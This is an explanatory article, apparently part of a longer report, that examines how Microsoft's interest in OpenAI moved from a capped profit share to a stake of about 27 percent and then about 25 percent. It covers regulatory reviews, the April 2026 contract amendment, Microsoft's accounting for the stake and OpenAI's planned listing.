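Microsoft did not notify US authorities of the 2023 investment. The Los Angeles Times cited a person familiar with the matter, who said this was because the deal did not amount to control under US law and because OpenAI was a nonprofit, so an investment in it did not have to be reported, whatever the amount.

The second reason is odd, because Microsoft's money went into the for-profit business and not the charity. But the business was an LLC, and US notification rules treat unincorporated businesses differently from corporations. An investor in an LLC generally has to notify only if it gains control, defined as a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business dissolves. A 49 percent profit share is just below that threshold. The threshold may help explain the figure, but this is only an inference from the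 arithmetic, and it fits poorly with the 75 percent first stage that Semafor reported, if the contract kept that stage.

US merger law applies even to deals that companies don't have to notify to regulators. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers any purchase of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, so a regulator need not show control. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships for a study rather than a merger review.

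The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson agreed with only part of it (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The report is hard to use as evidence about Microsoft because it often describes what "at least one" partnership contained without naming the companies.

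One heading in the staff report says the partnerships gave the cloud companies "significant equity". The text beneath it refers more carefully to ownership interests "in, or rights to profits from", the AI developers. The staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI. They repeated a reported cap of $92 billion on Microsoft's profits, more than a year before the parties to Musk's lawsuit argued over that number in court.

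The FTC staff also described "circular spending", in which an AI developer commits to spend much of an investment on the investor's cloud. This limits what the investor can lose. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The report adds that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. It also notes that after Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, it was still due to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders.

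### Since October 2025

No authority appears to have reopened the merger question since OpenAI's conversion in October 2025. The latest entry on the CMA's case page is the full decision of April 2025. The German office and the European Commission had said they would keep watching, but neither seems to have announced a new review.

Regulators have instead turned to Microsoft's wider power in software and cloud computing. In an ongoing broad antitrust investigation, FTC officials asked Microsoft's rivals about its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its cut of OpenAI's revenue, according to Holmes, in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*. The investigation continued after Ferguson became FTC chair, Fortune (2025) reported. In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC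 Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes the issue as whether Microsoft illegally monopolized parts of business computing, not whether it controls OpenAI.

The UK's CMA (2026) proposed on 16 October 2026 to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. This status would let the CMA impose rules on how Microsoft treats customers and competitors in that market, without first having to show that Microsoft had acquired control of another company. The CMA's OpenAI case had failed on that point.

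## The October 2025 conversion into shares, and the stake since

Microsoft became a shareholder in OpenAI on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that must pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft gave up its capped profit share and received a stake of roughly 27 percent in the new company. By the end of June 2026 the stake had fallen to about 25 percent because OpenAI had raised more money from investors.

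### Why OpenAI switched to shares

The exchange was a "recapitalization", in which a company's owners swap one kind of claim on it for another. Each OpenAI investor traded a right to profits up to a fixed limit for a percentage of the company, with no limit on what that percentage could be worth.

New investors had good reasons to want the conversion. Under the old structure, they could lose their entire investment, but a cap limited their gains. They would also have shared OpenAI's profits with earlier investors, who were already due well over $200 billion before reaching their own caps. Shares are easier to price and sell, and they make a stock market listing much simpler. Fortune reported that the October agreement also lifted a restriction on OpenAI raising capital that dated from its 2019 partnership with Microsoft.

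The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps. If OpenAI had eventually distributed $1 trillion in profits under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received more than $700 billion, based on figures David Schizer gave at Musk's trial and not counting any yearly increases in the caps or payments to later investors. A shareholder with 26 percent, the Foundation's stake at the conversion, would receive $260 billion. But the Foundation no longer has to wait for other investors to reach their limits, and its shares already have a value.

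The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. He said the office had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and on safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

### What 27 percent and 32.5 percent mean

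OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's investment was worth approximately $135 billion, a stake of roughly 27 percent "on an as-converted diluted basis". This basis counts every convertible interest, option and share award as if it were already ordinary shares. For example, if a company has issued 90 shares and promised employees 10 more, an investor with 27 shares owns 30 percent of the issued shares but 27 percent on a diluted basis. Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI's issued shares may therefore have been somewhat higher than 27.

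Dividing $135 billion by 27 percent gives a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

The companies also said that Microsoft's stake was 32.5 percent excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which they did not list. A fall from 32.5 to 27 percent means that Microsoft kept about 83 percent of its earlier proportion, so the new investors took about 17 percent of the diluted total. With OpenAI valued at $500 billion, their holdings were worth about $85 billion. Because "roughly 27 percent" is rounded, the new investors' share could be from about 15 to 18 percent. It would be slightly higher if the 27 percent includes anything Microsoft bought in those rounds, since it took part in the October 2024 round.

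A capped profit share does not correspond to any single percentage of a company, so the 32.5 percent figure is not the stake Microsoft had owned all along, and it does not correct the 49 percent claim. Microsoft would have received 49 percent of $100 billion in total profits, but its $92 billion limit would have reduced its share of $1 trillion to about 9 percent.

The companies therefore had to negotiate how many shares the old right was worth, which depended on how much profit they expected OpenAI to make. Leaving aside the yearly increases in the cap, a permanent 27 percent of distributed profits would give Microsoft more than the old right only if total distributed profits exceeded about $341 billion. Microsoft also had bargaining power because the conversion needed its approval, and the two companies settled the stake together with cloud contracts and technology rights. A different package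 could have given Microsoft a different percentage in exchange for the same old right.

The exchange looks favorable to Microsoft at OpenAI's 2025 valuation. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion on paper, while the old contract capped payments to Microsoft at $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one yearly increase of 20 percent.

### Why the largest stake does not bring control

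At the conversion, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If the company was worth $500 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion and those of employees and other investors about $235 billion.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and an investor with 27 percent can often decide the outcome when the other owners are numerous and divided. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft could own more shares than the Foundation and still be unable to choose a single director. New funding rounds reduce the Foundation's percentage too, but its power to appoint directors does not depend on how many shares it owns.

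Microsoft can still influence OpenAI without choosing its directors, especially by supplying computing power, as the CMA had found. The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026 changed that supply arrangement considerably.

### The cloud contract and the April 2026 amendment

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could buy from other suppliers without asking Microsoft first.

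Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032. Its license was exclusive, and OpenAI could offer its API only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified AGI.

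Six months later, the companies replaced most of these terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, although new products would normally come to Azure first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of its technology's progress, but the total would be capped. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement also described Microsoft as "a major shareholder", which would have been wrong before the October 2025 conversion.

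Microsoft became a shareholder at around the same time as it gave up several of the exclusive rights that had worried regulators. A regulator could learn little about the loss of those rights from the size of Microsoft's stake.

### Revenue share, profit share and shares

The April amendment limited OpenAI's *revenue* payments, and this limit is easy to confuse with the old cap on Microsoft's *profit* share. A revenue share is a cut of sales, which the company owes even when it is losing money. Suppose OpenAI sells $100 of services that cost it $120 to provide. With a hypothetical 10 percent revenue share, Microsoft would receive $10. With a profit share, it would receive nothing. A shareholder would also receive nothing that year, but would still own part of the company and could sell that stake.

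| Microsoft's claim | What it is paid from | If OpenAI makes a loss | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit share | Distributed profits | Pays nothing | $92 billion, before yearly increases | Replaced by shares in October 2025 |
| Revenue share | OpenAI's sales | Still pays | A total cap, since April 2026 | Through 2030 |
| Shares | Dividends, or the price from a sale | No profit to distribute, but the shares may keep their value | None | As long as Microsoft keeps them |

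OpenAI also pays Microsoft for cloud services. In its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, a single figure covering both the revenue share and other commercial arrangements. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year.

These sums have grown quickly. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft took in that quarter from either Xbox or search and advertising. None of it was a return on its shares in OpenAI, and not all of it was profit, because Microsoft has to pay for the data centers that OpenAI uses.

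### From 27 to 25 percent

Microsoft still put its stake at about 27 percent in its quarterly report for the period to 31 March 2026. Three months later, its annual report put the stake at about 25 percent, again on an as-converted basis. Microsoft attributed the decrease over the year to the recapitalization and "other funding activity".

A shareholder's percentage falls when a company issues new shares to other people, even if the shareholder sells nothing. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives its valuation as $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors in this round bought about 14 percent of the company, which would shrink a 27 percent stake to about 23 percent.

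This estimate is lower than the 25 percent that Microsoft reported, and rounding does not explain the difference, because even a starting stake of 27.5 percent would have fallen below 24. OpenAI may not have issued all the new shares by the end of June, or Microsoft may have bought some of them. A fall from 27 to 25 percent fits new shares worth about $63 billion, roughly half the round. If OpenAI had yet to issue the rest, Microsoft's stake would drop toward 23 percent. That figure is also only an estimate from the size of the round, so the 25 percent in the annual report is better evidence.

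Microsoft's stake fell from 27 percent in October 2025 to 25 percent, but its value rose from $135 billion to about $213 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. An investor loses from dilution only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth.

### The stake in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft records its stake at far less than $213 billion. Its annual report lists $12.0 billion for all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI. Under that method, the recorded value changes with OpenAI's financial results, so a higher price in a funding round does not by itself raise it to the market price.

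Microsoft also writes in the report that its "liquidation rights and priorities" differ from its ownership interest. If OpenAI closed and distributed its assets, Microsoft would not necessarily receive 25 percent of them. Microsoft therefore calculates its gain or loss from the change in what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's accounts.

On this basis, Microsoft reported a pre-tax net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. It had reported losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two years before. Most of the $6.5 billion was the dilution gain from the October recapitalization. The net gain does not mean that OpenAI had become profitable or had paid Microsoft a dividend.

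OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's net income has since been small. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the three months to September 2026, shows that OpenAI added $207 million. In the same quarter of 2025, just before the conversion, OpenAI had reduced net income by about $3.1 billion.

By 30 June 2026, Microsoft had funded $11.9 billion of its $13.0 billion commitment to OpenAI, only $0.2 billion more than six months earlier.

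### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing. A confidential filing lets the US securities regulator review a company's documents before investors can see them. OpenAI stressed at the time that it had not decided to go public, Richmond reported.

In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" given concerns about AI safety, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that the company's new target was the first half of 2027, but did not name a source.

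According to EconoTimes, OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected. If OpenAI completes the smaller round on those terms and Microsoft does not take part, a 25 percent stake would fall to an estimated 24.6 percent and be worth about $307 billion.

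As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the listing documents it would have to publish before selling shares to the public. US rules require these documents to list every shareholder with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Investors could then see how many shares Microsoft owns and what votes they carry, instead of relying on a rounded percentage.
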